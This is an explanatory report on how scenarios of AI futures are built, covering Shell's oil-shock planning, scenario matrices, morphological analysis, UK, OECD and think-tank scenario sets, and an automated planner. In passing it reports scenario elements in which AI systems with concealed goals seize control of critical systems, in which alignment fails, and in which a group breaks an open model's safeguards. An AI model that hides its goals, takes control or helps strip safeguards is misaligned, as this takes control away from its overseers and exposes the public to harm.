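# How scenarios of AI futures are built, and whether they should state what drives change

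## What a scenario is and where the methods came from

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. Planners usually write several together, without claiming that any one of them will happen. Military analysts in the United States took up the method in the 1950s, and companies and governments followed. Researchers have lately applied it to artificial intelligence. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of computing papers and found 59 studies that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Of these, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and 20 of those appeared in 2022 or later.

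### One question, two kinds of answer

Suppose a labour ministry asks how many office jobs AI will do in 2030. It could ask for a forecast, which is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is. *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, by the consultancy Forrester, predicts that the United States will lose 6.1% of its jobs to AI and automation by that year, or 10.4 million jobs of all kinds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts a different question, and the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030. Both figures could be right, because AI can assist with a job for years without removing it. But the ministry has to decide what it means for AI to "do" a job before it can use either of them.

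Much of a forecast's value comes from that precision, because events can prove it right or wrong and people can see where forecasts disagree. When the prediction platform Metaculus launched its labour forecasting site, it pointed out that the US government expected employment to grow by about 3% over the next decade, while its own forecasters expected it to fall by about 3%. A ministry that must put one figure for unemployment benefit in its budget needs a forecast, but if the forecast is wrong, the ministry will not have prepared for any other outcome.

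*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels that AI capability might reach by 2030, named slow, moderate and rapid. The three short scenarios of office work below start from those levels. Their AI capabilities come from the study, but the offices are invented.

- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. An insurer's claims department keeps its staff, who draft letters faster and check more of them.
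- In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days. The insurer dismisses hardly anyone, but it stops replacing clerks who leave, and graduates find few openings.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. New insurers with a handful of employees undercut the old ones, which then close whole departments.

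Nobody claims that any of these scenarios will happen, so they can't be marked right or wrong as forecasts can. They are useful for testing plans. Suppose the ministry intends to retrain clerks as paralegals. The plan looks sensible in the slow scenario and doubtful in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario it fails, because AI does the paralegals' work too. The ministry has found a weakness in its plan without knowing which future will arrive.

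Scenarios and forecasts can also be combined. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents how likely each level of progress was, and the average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 61.4%. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* gives the split as 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid. A set of scenarios with probabilities attached contains a forecast, and later events can be evidence against that forecast.

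### The terms

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found more agreement about what a scenario is than one would expect from decades of complaints that there is none. They collected 405 statements of what scenarios are, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words used in them. By their combined definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible story or description about the future and the forces outside its users' control, and it belongs to a set whose members differ in some meaningful way.

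Their list of the 26 most frequent terms has no word for a cause. It includes "event" and "state" but not "cause", "force" or "mechanism". Word counts are crude evidence, and Kees van der Heijden, a former Shell planner they quote, held that scenarios come from causal thinking. Still, a description of the future can satisfy the usual definitions without explaining what brought that future about.

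A *critical uncertainty* is a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose direction is unknown. The pace of AI progress is one. How employers respond to capable AI is another, and it may matter more, since Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. The three office scenarios are flawed because they vary the pace of progress but rely on unstated assumptions about how employers respond.

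The one-day and five-day software jobs relate to a common measure in AI research, the *time horizon*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Planners also use the phrase for the number of years a plan covers, but here it always has the AI meaning.

A *stability assumption* is anything a scenario holds constant, whether or not its author says so. The office scenarios assume that labour law stays as it is and that customers will accept a decision from a machine. Karger and colleagues raised one such matter explicitly when they told respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use.

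A *mechanism of change* is a recurrent causal process, with named actors and conditions, that turns one state of affairs into another. The definition draws on *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI gradually takes power away from people. One of Jedlička's examples is the bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a bank will fail, and the withdrawals make it fail even if its finances were sound. The moderate office scenario also contains a small mechanism. When AI costs less than a new recruit and dismissals are expensive, managers stop replacing clerks, and office employment shrinks as people leave. The statement "AI cuts office employment by a fifth" would give the result without the mechanism.

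A *theory of change* is a general account of what makes technologies and societies change, from which particular mechanisms follow. Technological determinism is one such theory. In its strong form, as Jedlička describes it, technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes; in its weak form, society resists but technical momentum still dominates. Sociologists who explain change mainly through conflict and organised groups have a different theory, and would look for different mechanisms in the same office. Charities and government programmes also use "theory of change" to mean an account of how their own activities will produce the results they want, but this report uses the phrase only in the general sense.

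### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

Herman Kahn studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He borrowed the word "scenario" from film. Spaniol and Rowland repeat the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because the newer word "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. According to the same story, Kahn liked that the word emphasised telling a story over making a forecast. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2014), Kahn laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union, without attaching probabilities to them, and so convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently.

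Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener later described scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events", so the order of events was part of the idea early on. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute after leaving RAND, and the institute's *The Use of Scenarios* explains that writing out a sequence forces analysts to deal with details and dynamics they could avoid in an abstract discussion. It also shows them the branching points, where one decision changes what happens next.

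The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by two former Shell employees, traces the company's scenario work to 1965, when Shell introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and also assigned a company veteran, Ted Newland, to think about the future. Shell abandoned the planning system in the early 1970s. Newland's work grew into a scenario team, which Pierre Wack joined from Shell's French company.

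Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, begins with a failure in France. His group built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise its rules on oil. The scenarios led to obvious, conflicting strategies. Shell's first company-wide set, in 1971, had the same problem. Its four scenarios were consistent and included numbers, but senior managers could not draw any decisions from them.

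The team then studied the decision-makers, asking what each oil-producing government would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to fall, so Iran would gain by raising prices and perhaps pumping less. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. Wack concluded that no major exporter had both large reserves and a large need for the revenue. Meanwhile, demand for imported oil was about to climb faster than before. Together, these facts implied that producers would hold back supply and prices would jump.

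In September 1972 the team presented scenarios in which oil supply was disrupted at the time of a price renegotiation due in 1975. It also presented a second group of scenarios in which oil stayed plentiful. One of these required three miracles at once: huge discoveries everywhere, producers happy to drain their reserves for money they could not use, and no accident or war that would require spare capacity. The team wanted to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as usual. The oil embargo began in the autumn of 1973.

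This episode made scenario planning famous. Wack's team correctly identified the cause of the price rise but got the date wrong. By 1973, Wack no longer treated the rise as one possibility among several. He called it "predetermined", by which he meant that it had already happened, or almost certainly would, but its consequences had yet to unfold. His example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, from which people downstream can tell what will reach them in a few days. The part of the work that came true was therefore closer to a forecast than to a scenario, although the team left the timing and size of the rise open. Even so, Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they heard in the 1972 presentations. Wilkinson and Kupers add that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and that the scenario operation has come close to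 closure at least three times.

### Workshops and formal methods

Shell's approach spread anyway. Wilkinson and Kupers cite an estimate from a US government report that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process. The version most consultants know crosses two uncertainties to make a grid of four futures. Peter Schwartz, who ran the Shell team in the early 1980s, promoted it at the consultancy Global Business Network. The grid was never central to Shell's own practice, and it looks much like the French exercise that had disappointed Wack.

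*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) describes two further schools, whose members wanted more calculation. In the United States, Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon built quantitative techniques, including one that estimates how one event changes the probability of another, so the American use of probabilities came from Kahn's successors rather than from Kahn. In France, Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel started a tradition called *la prospective*, and Michel Godet later gave it computer tools.

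van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, draw the line between an intuitive approach and a formal one. The intuitive school treats scenario writing as an art and relies on group sessions, storylines and knowledge that nobody can easily put into numbers. The formal school treats it as analysis, and prefers quantified knowledge and computer simulation. A workshop can follow an unexpected idea wherever it leads, but an outsider will struggle to reconstruct why the group kept one story and dropped another. A formal method leaves a record to check, at the price of squeezing human behaviour into scores or equations. Some projects use both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote storylines for its emissions scenarios first and then ran them through models.

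### Three questions about the future

Scenarios differ in the questions they answer as well as in their methods. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts them into three types, each with two varieties, which FoAM's *Scenario methods* lists by name.

| Type | Question | Varieties | For the labour ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecasts; what-if | How many office jobs will go by 2030, or will go if AI progress is rapid? |
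| Explorative | What can happen? | External; strategic | What could employers do with AI, and what could follow from the ministry's own choices? |
| Normative | How can a specific target be reached? | Preserving; transforming | How could office employment hold steady, within present institutions or by changing them? |

Börjeson and colleagues include the predictive type because many practitioners use the word "scenario" that way, though they concede that Kahn and Wiener would have objected. Under the definitions above, a predictive scenario is a forecast, and a what-if scenario is a conditional forecast. For example, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the share of US adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if progress is rapid.

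Normative scenarios start from a chosen future and work back to the present. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* gave an early description of the procedure, which is to pick a future to achieve or avoid, then ask what sequence of events might lead there. Most of the AI scenarios that people argue about are presented as explorative, but readers often take them for predictions, especially when they include dates.

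### End states and sequences

AI scenarios come in two forms. An *end-state scenario* describes the world at a chosen date, with little about how it got there. A *step-by-step scenario* is a dated sequence in which each stage is meant to follow from the one before. Van Notten and colleagues compare the first to a photograph and the second to a film.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a set of end-state scenarios. It combines two factors, the advance of AI and the readiness of workers, to describe four possible states of employment in 2030. In one of them, Supercharged Progress, AI has improved exponentially, productivity has soared and many jobs have disappeared, while new occupations grow fast. The UK government has published scenarios of the same general form. The best-known step-by-step example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues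 published in April 2025.

Each form suits a different purpose. A ministry can test its retraining plan against four pictures of 2030 in an afternoon, and the pictures are easy to compare because they all describe the same year. A sequence takes longer to absorb, but readers can find its errors sooner because they can check the early stages against events before the later ones are due.

A scenario that recounts a sequence of events does not necessarily explain more than one that describes a single point in time. "Firms adopt AI agents in March and office employment falls in June" gives an order of events but no mechanism, so a reader cannot tell whether employment would still fall if firms adopted the agents a year later. A description of 2030 can mention no earlier date and still explain that insurers have few clerks because managers found it cheaper to stop hiring than to dismiss staff.

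## Choosing the uncertainties and combining them into a set

Every set of scenarios starts with a decision about what will differ between them. The labour ministry could vary the pace of AI progress, the behaviour of employers or the state of world trade, but varying everything would produce hundreds of scenarios, which nobody will read. Planners therefore pick a few critical uncertainties, give each one two or more possible values, and combine the values. The methods differ mainly in how many uncertainties they allow and in how they reduce the many combinations to a handful of scenarios. Few methods require planners to write down what causes what.

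### Two uncertainties, four futures

The two-by-two matrix is the simplest method. A group lists the factors that might matter, ranks them by importance and uncertainty, and takes the top two. It then names two opposite outcomes for each. Crossing the two factors gives four quadrants, and the group writes a story for each. The World Economic Forum built its four futures for jobs this way.

Four futures are easy to remember, and a group can sketch them in a day, but the axes leave out every other uncertainty. Suppose the ministry believes five uncertainties matter, each with two outcomes. A matrix uses two of them, so each quadrant covers eight combinations of the other three. Whoever writes the story has to choose one of the eight, usually without saying so. If strict labour law happens to appear only in the quadrant with advanced AI and skilled workers, a reader can't tell whether jobs survive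 there because of the skills or the law.

The choice of axes is also open, since five factors give ten possible matrices and each would lead to a different set of stories. The two axes are not always independent. A matrix of AI capability against AI adoption would have one less plausible corner, because it is hard to imagine very capable systems that hardly anyone uses without some special obstacle. The only causal information in a matrix is that each outcome on one axis can occur with each outcome on the other, and the group normally assumes this without testing it.

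### Crossing out what cannot coexist

*Morphological analysis* lets planners keep more factors. They list the possible values of each factor and remove combinations of values that cannot coexist. The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of values for each factor, so it grows quickly. Five factors with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, and judging them continuously at one a minute would take more than 18 years.

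Instead of judging every combination, planners can judge whether each pair of values can occur together. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each of those has 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 judgements. At a minute each, they take less than 19 hours. Rejecting one pair of values also removes every combination that contains it, 390,625 in this example. With five two-valued factors the method saves no labour, because there are 40 pairs to judge and only 32 combinations, but it still produces a list of rejected pairs that an outsider can dispute one at a time.

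However, rejecting a pair of outcomes doesn't record which one would prevent the other. Suppose planners decide that "AI agents do most office work" cannot coexist with "customers refuse to deal with machines". They might believe that customers' refusal would keep agents out of offices, or that good agents would change customers' minds. The entry in the table is the same either way. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene* that morphological analysis produces an end state but no sequence of events, and that the same is true of cross-impact balance, which scores how factors influence one another.

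### From 32 combinations to five

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) illustrates the whole procedure. The office, which advises ministers, prepared the scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and consulted more than 70 experts. It chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each one, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

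The team then used impact mapping and morphological analysis to test each outcome against every other. This removed 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent and left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a narrative for each. Thirteen combinations allow 1,287 different sets of five, so the vote could greatly affect the result. The office also scored the finished scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

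| Uncertainty (2023 set) | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation between countries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A matrix of capability against access would have put "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" in the same quadrant, though they are quite different futures. In the first, technology firms deploy narrow systems that automate jobs, and the public turns against them. In the second, general systems spread through the economy and daily life, and one of them may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully.

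No scenario scores above 3 on cooperation. The Government Office for Science left out largely favourable futures because it wanted policymakers to have problems to solve, and it assumed no new action by the UK government for the same reason. These choices suit a set meant for testing policies, but they also mean that the troubled look of all five futures is not evidence that trouble is likely.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, uses the same method with six uncertainties, because the effect of AI on jobs now has an axis of its own. Each axis runs from 1 to 5, and the office defines both ends in words. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a security score of 5 still allows some malicious use. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 different profiles, of which the office developed five:

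- **Slow Burn.** Progress slows, firms and public bodies limit what AI may do, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors.
- **Open Frontier.** Progress slows as well, but models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones. Many countries benefit, and malicious use becomes widespread.
- **Augmented Growth.** AI can automate most tasks of a remote worker, but humans stay involved in most of them and many new jobs appear.
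- **Transformation Economy.** AI is about as capable as in Augmented Growth, but it displaces a large share of cognitive workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
- **Take-Off.** AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and China race each other, and AI systems with concealed goals gain control over critical systems.

The office gives no probabilities and expects the real future to mix elements of all five.

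Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 on capability, for different reasons. In Slow Burn, developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and existing AI designs reach their limits. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce. A government could prepare for the second case by securing its supply of chips, but that wouldn't overcome the limits of existing designs. The scores don't show this difference. The difference comes from the narratives, which the office writes after settling the combinations.

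One causal assumption affects the whole set of scenarios. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. It lists this assumption as a limitation, since the law, public distrust or the habits of organisations could keep capable AI out of use. None of the five scenarios describes such a future, although it would matter a great deal to a ministry planning for job losses.

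### One factor or nine

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) contains a much narrower set of scenarios. They differ only in whether progress in AI capability stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Nine indicators describe the resulting capabilities, covering abilities such as language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation. Each indicator has five levels, with level 5 roughly equal to human performance. The best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine.

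| OECD scenario | Indicator levels in 2030 | Software time horizon in 2030, at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 2 or 3 on all nine | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 4 on language, 2 or 3 on the rest | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 4 on six, 3 on social and physical abilities | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 on seven, 4 on the two physical abilities | More than a month |

The time horizons come from simple rules. In recent years the software horizon has doubled about every seven months. If that pace holds, eight doublings fit between October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends, and the middle of 2030. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so only four or five fit into the same period. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so about 15 fit, while in Progress Stalls there is only one.

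The first scenario, Progress Stalls, is already out of date. According to the Government Office for Science, leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks at about the same success rate by February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. Those tasks are three times as long as the ones models can complete in 2030 under the scenario.

The OECD scenarios vary only one factor, which makes them easy to compare and lets other agencies add their own assumptions about law or employment. But they leave out the economic effects of capable AI, which were the main source of disagreement among the experts Karger and colleagues surveyed. The main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their present relative rates, but each has two variants that drop this assumption. In one variant, Forgetful AI, systems become creative and good at checking their own reasoning but still cannot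 reliably learn from experience.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how each scenario might come about, which tells readers more about causes than a table of scores does. But these descriptions list alternative causes. For example, progress could stall because existing techniques reach a limit, investment collapses, the public grows cautious, or policy stops development, intentionally or not. All four causes lead to the same indicator levels. Those levels are enough for a ministry that only has to cope with the result, but one that wanted to restart progress would need to know what had caused the stall.

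*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, which has also published a detailed account of how it built them. The team listed 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no statement with a threshold. Automated AI research, for example, counts as achieved when AI agents can speed up the entire research process at least threefold. Nine such statements give 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

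The team cut 25 factors to nine by looking for those that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped factors that mainly act through others, such as a public backlash, which would matter mainly by making a treaty or a halt to development more likely. It also dropped factors that mainly result from others, such as job losses, which the team thought depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. So the method does record some beliefs about causes, in the reasons for leaving factors out.

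The UK government made the opposite choice about jobs. It separated job losses from adoption so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with its effect on employment, and two of its 2026 scenarios combine similar AI capabilities with very different labour markets. The two scenarios should not differ so much if job losses follow mainly from what AI can do, but if the losses depend on employers, law and bargaining, the Centre left out something important. Each group made its judgement about what causes job losses before it had combined any of its uncertainties.

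The Centre then removed combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, working through pairs and triplets of factors. Four of its rules show how different these grounds are:

- The team ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would otherwise give AI such priority.
- It ruled out a world with no treaty in which one developer is a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. By the Centre's own definitions, a Chinese developer with a year's lead would meet all these conditions, so the rule quietly assumes that no such developer appears.
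- Where AI research is not automated, it set aside the question of whether anyone can reliably make very advanced systems share their developers' goals. Less capable systems make that question less urgent.
- It left out worlds with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. The team thought such worlds plausible, but considered misuse more relevant to policymakers.

Applied on their own, these four rules reduce 512 combinations to 210. The team used its judgement to group the remaining combinations into about ten types, then revised the types after comments from 20 outside experts. Only the first two rules concern what can coexist. A reader who took the remaining combinations to be the only possible ones would wrongly conclude from the fourth rule that powerful open models always bring large-scale misuse.

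The published version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, is simpler. It arranges the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

The endings show causes better than the yes-or-no statements do, because the two versions share a history up to a particular event. In Plateau, a leading company begins a last, enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, investors leave, and cheap, modest AI becomes part of daily life. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks the model's safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them to attack poorly defended businesses and local governments.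 A reader can see what separates the two futures and ask whether it would make that difference. Arms Race got one of its endings in a similar way. The team had assumed that rivalry would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long stand-off was more realistic, so the Centre wrote both.

### Asking experts about the pieces

Experts usually join the process late, to vote on combinations or comment on drafts. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) consulted them earlier for *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, surveying them about the likelihood and impact of different conditions under advanced AI. Respondents were more uncertain about a future dominated by a single powerful AI agent than about one with many interacting agents. They were especially concerned about alignment failures, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

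*Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a request for participants in the survey, asks people to rank individual elements of possible scenarios. A morphological model then compares the elements, combines them and sorts them into clusters. According to *AI Alternative Futures*, another account of the project, the model has 14 dimensions, compared with two in a standard risk matrix.

Rating the elements separately helps guard against a common bias. People tend to overestimate how likely a detailed, well-told story is, even though every added detail makes it less likely, and a bare list of elements gives them no story to sway them. The drawback is that separate ratings don't show how the elements are related. Two conditions with even odds might occur together half the time or never, depending on what connects them. The model has to derive that connection from judgements about compatibility, which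 don't specify which condition affects the other either. A cluster can therefore combine conditions that have no common cause.

### Choosing scenarios that differ

Planners then choose a few of the consistent combinations that differ enough to be worth testing a plan against. The UK office put this choice to a vote. The Centre for Future Generations asked whether changing one factor would alter what a policymaker should do, and merged the scenarios where it would not. The OECD spaced its scenarios along a single scale.

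Planners can also measure how much two scenarios differ, for example by simply adding up the gaps between their scores. By this measure, the scenarios in the UK's 2023 table are fairly well spread. The largest total is 13 points out of a possible 20, between Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI Disappoints. The closest pairs, each 5 points apart, are Unpredictable Advanced AI with AI "Wild West", and AI Disrupts the Workforce with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge.

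However, the measure gives a one-point difference in safety the same weight as a one-point difference in use, and few users would agree with that. A labour ministry would want scenarios that differ in how employers use AI, while a defence ministry would care more about cooperation between states. Two futures can also be far apart on the measure and still call for the same retraining plan. The Centre's question about what a policymaker should do is harder to answer consistently, but the answer is more useful to a planner.

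Selecting scenarios for their differences also favours extreme ones. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, but mostly expected ones in line with the two middle cases, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. A set with only the two outer cases would be more diverse but would omit what those experts thought most likely. A more diverse set covers a wider range of futures, but the number of scenarios of a given kind does not indicate how probable that kind of future is.

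### Letting a program search for scenarios

Judging combinations and writing narratives takes months, so researchers have tried to automate the work, some by having language models draft the scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues cite a foresight exercise in which participants used generative AI to create future scenarios, and a system that generates traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. They object that such texts read smoothly but often contradict themselves, and that models invent facts. The supporting studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. A fluent draft would still need checking, because a language model can give a convincing reason for almost any outcome.

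Their own program, Polyscene, appeared in October 2026 and uses no language model. It is an automated planner, which searches for sequences of events that a set of rules permits. An analyst writes the rules, which specify who the actors are, what each wants, which events can happen, and what each event requires and changes. In an example loosely based on the 1973 oil shock, an importing country can resupply its ally only if war has broken out. The oil producers can impose an embargo only after the resupply, and only while they act together.

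The program then finds every chain of events up to a fixed length and discards any that contain a contradiction, such as an embargo that continues after the producers have split. It also discards a chain if an actor does something that neither serves its aims nor answers another actor, if an outside event leads to nothing, or if a step is unconnected to what came before. The chain must change something the organisation cares about and end somewhere the organisation did not already expect. With a limit of three events, the rules of the oil example allow 14 chains, counting the empty one, and two pass these tests. In one, war leads to the resupply and then to the embargo. In the other, the producers split and the importer's economy grows.

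Polyscene measures the diversity of a set of scenarios exactly, as the number of different endings in it. The analyst names the factors that distinguish one future from another, and two scenarios count as different only if those factors end with different values. The program returns one scenario for every ending it can reach, without favoring familiar or likely ones.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. With at most five events, the program reached eight of these combinations. Five pairs went to war in at least one scenario, and three of them went on to fight by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other ten pairs stayed at peace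 in every scenario, and none of them fought in that period.

The starting data already classed seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars were among those seven, so the program narrowed seven candidates to five, which is useful but modest. The team also designed the rules after the wars had begun, although it took the types of event from an older catalogue and set the thresholds using data from 2020. It offers the comparison as an illustration, not a test, and did not run Polyscene against a workshop, a language model or any other method on the same question.

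A second trial covered four shipping routes over the same five years. The program found three endings for each route. One came true at the Suez Canal, one at the port of Baltimore and, for one shipping service, one at the Panama Canal. None came true at the Strait of Hormuz. This count excludes the ship that blocked Suez for six days in March 2021, because the team had used that event to set its thresholds. The program missed the factory stoppages in Europe in January 2024 because reaching them would have taken more than five events. It also could not predict that a shipping line would send cargo across Panama by rail, because the model didn't include a railway.

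Polyscene records far more about causes than a table of compatible outcomes does, because every event has stated conditions and effects. But the analyst has to supply those causes, and the program's measure of diversity doesn't take them into account. If two chains of events reach the same ending, the program treats them as one scenario and keeps whichever it finds first. When it runs on several processor threads, it returns the same endings but may give different chains of events leading to them.

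The Suez results show why that matters. One scenario ended with container ships sailing round Africa while the canal was open, as they did from December 2023. In the scenario, the ships diverted because an accident blocked the canal, and the authorities then cleared it. The actual cause was attacks on ships in the Red Sea. The model included attacks as a possible event, but the program did not produce a scenario in which they caused the diversion because it had already found one with the same ending. A manufacturer who relied on that scenario might have stocked only enough parts for a few weeks of delay, but the ships were still taking the longer route two years later.

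## Should a scenario say what causes the change?

The manufacturer in the Suez example was right about the outcome but wrong about its cause. Had it known the cause, it could have judged how long the diversion might last and what could end it. Many planners still prefer to agree on an outcome and leave its causes open, and some of their reasons are good.

### What a mechanism contains

A mechanism is most useful to a planner when it has six parts: the actors, their starting condition, the process, the result, the speed, and whatever would stop it. The last two are the easiest to leave out.

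In the moderate office scenario, managers stop replacing clerks who leave, so the department shrinks only as fast as clerks leave. If a tenth of them go each year, it will be about 41% smaller after five years. But once every insurer has stopped hiring, clerks will have fewer jobs to move to, so fewer will leave and the shrinkage will slow. A reader told only that "office employment falls by 2030" would have no reason to expect this slowdown.

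The statement "by 2030 adoption is low" leaves out even more. In its Slow Burn scenario, the Government Office for Science gives adoption the lowest score and attributes this to four constraints: social acceptance, the reliability of AI systems, legal liability, and how well organisations adapt. Populist parties in the scenario also campaign against AI, which deters some organisations from using it. The table uses the insurer from the office scenarios to separate two of these causes.

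| Part | Unreliable systems | Organised resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Insurers, customers, courts | Clerks, unions, political parties, insurers |
| Starting condition | AI agents settle most claims correctly but make rare, costly mistakes | AI agents settle claims well, and clerks have no comparable jobs to go to |
| Process | Customers sue over mistakes, so managers make a person check every decision | Dismissals bring unions new members, and strikes force insurers to limit AI |
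| Result in 2030 | AI drafts decisions and people make them | AI drafts decisions and people make them |
| Speed | Gradual, one firm at a time | Sudden, after a large round of dismissals |
| What would stop it | Systems that make fewer mistakes | Compensation, guaranteed jobs or a split among the unions |

The result is the same in both columns, but the policies are different. If unreliable systems are the problem, the labour ministry could pay for testing, publish error rates and settle who is liable for mistakes. None of that would persuade a union whose members expect to lose their jobs, and proof that the agents work would probably alarm them further. Guaranteeing jobs might end the strikes, but it would not make the agents more accurate.

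Better AI also affects the two mechanisms differently. It removes the obstacle in one case and strengthens the resistance in the other. For the Slow Burn scenario, the Government Office for Science expects more growth in the years to 2040, and possibly more job losses, if reliability and public trust improve together. But they might not, and a ministry that knew only the 2030 outcome could not tell whether low adoption was likely to last.

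### Two scenarios of gradual decline

The same problem arises with much larger outcomes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. In the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative route, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken institutions for years, until a modest shock makes them collapse. Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against the decisive route with central controls like those on nuclear weapons, and against the accumulative route with a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share their findings.

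Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Fabricated video and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She calls this the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms, from manipulation to rights infringement.

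Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, because those systems would rely less on human work and thought. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past few centuries because they needed them to work and fight, and that states will have less reason to treat them well once AI can do both.

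Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might fail to stop this. Citizens could use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profits on influencing the state and public opinion. That influence would then increase their profits. This is a *positive feedback loop*, in which the effects of a change strengthen it. *Negative feedback* counteracts a change, as when clerks stop leaving because nobody else is hiring.

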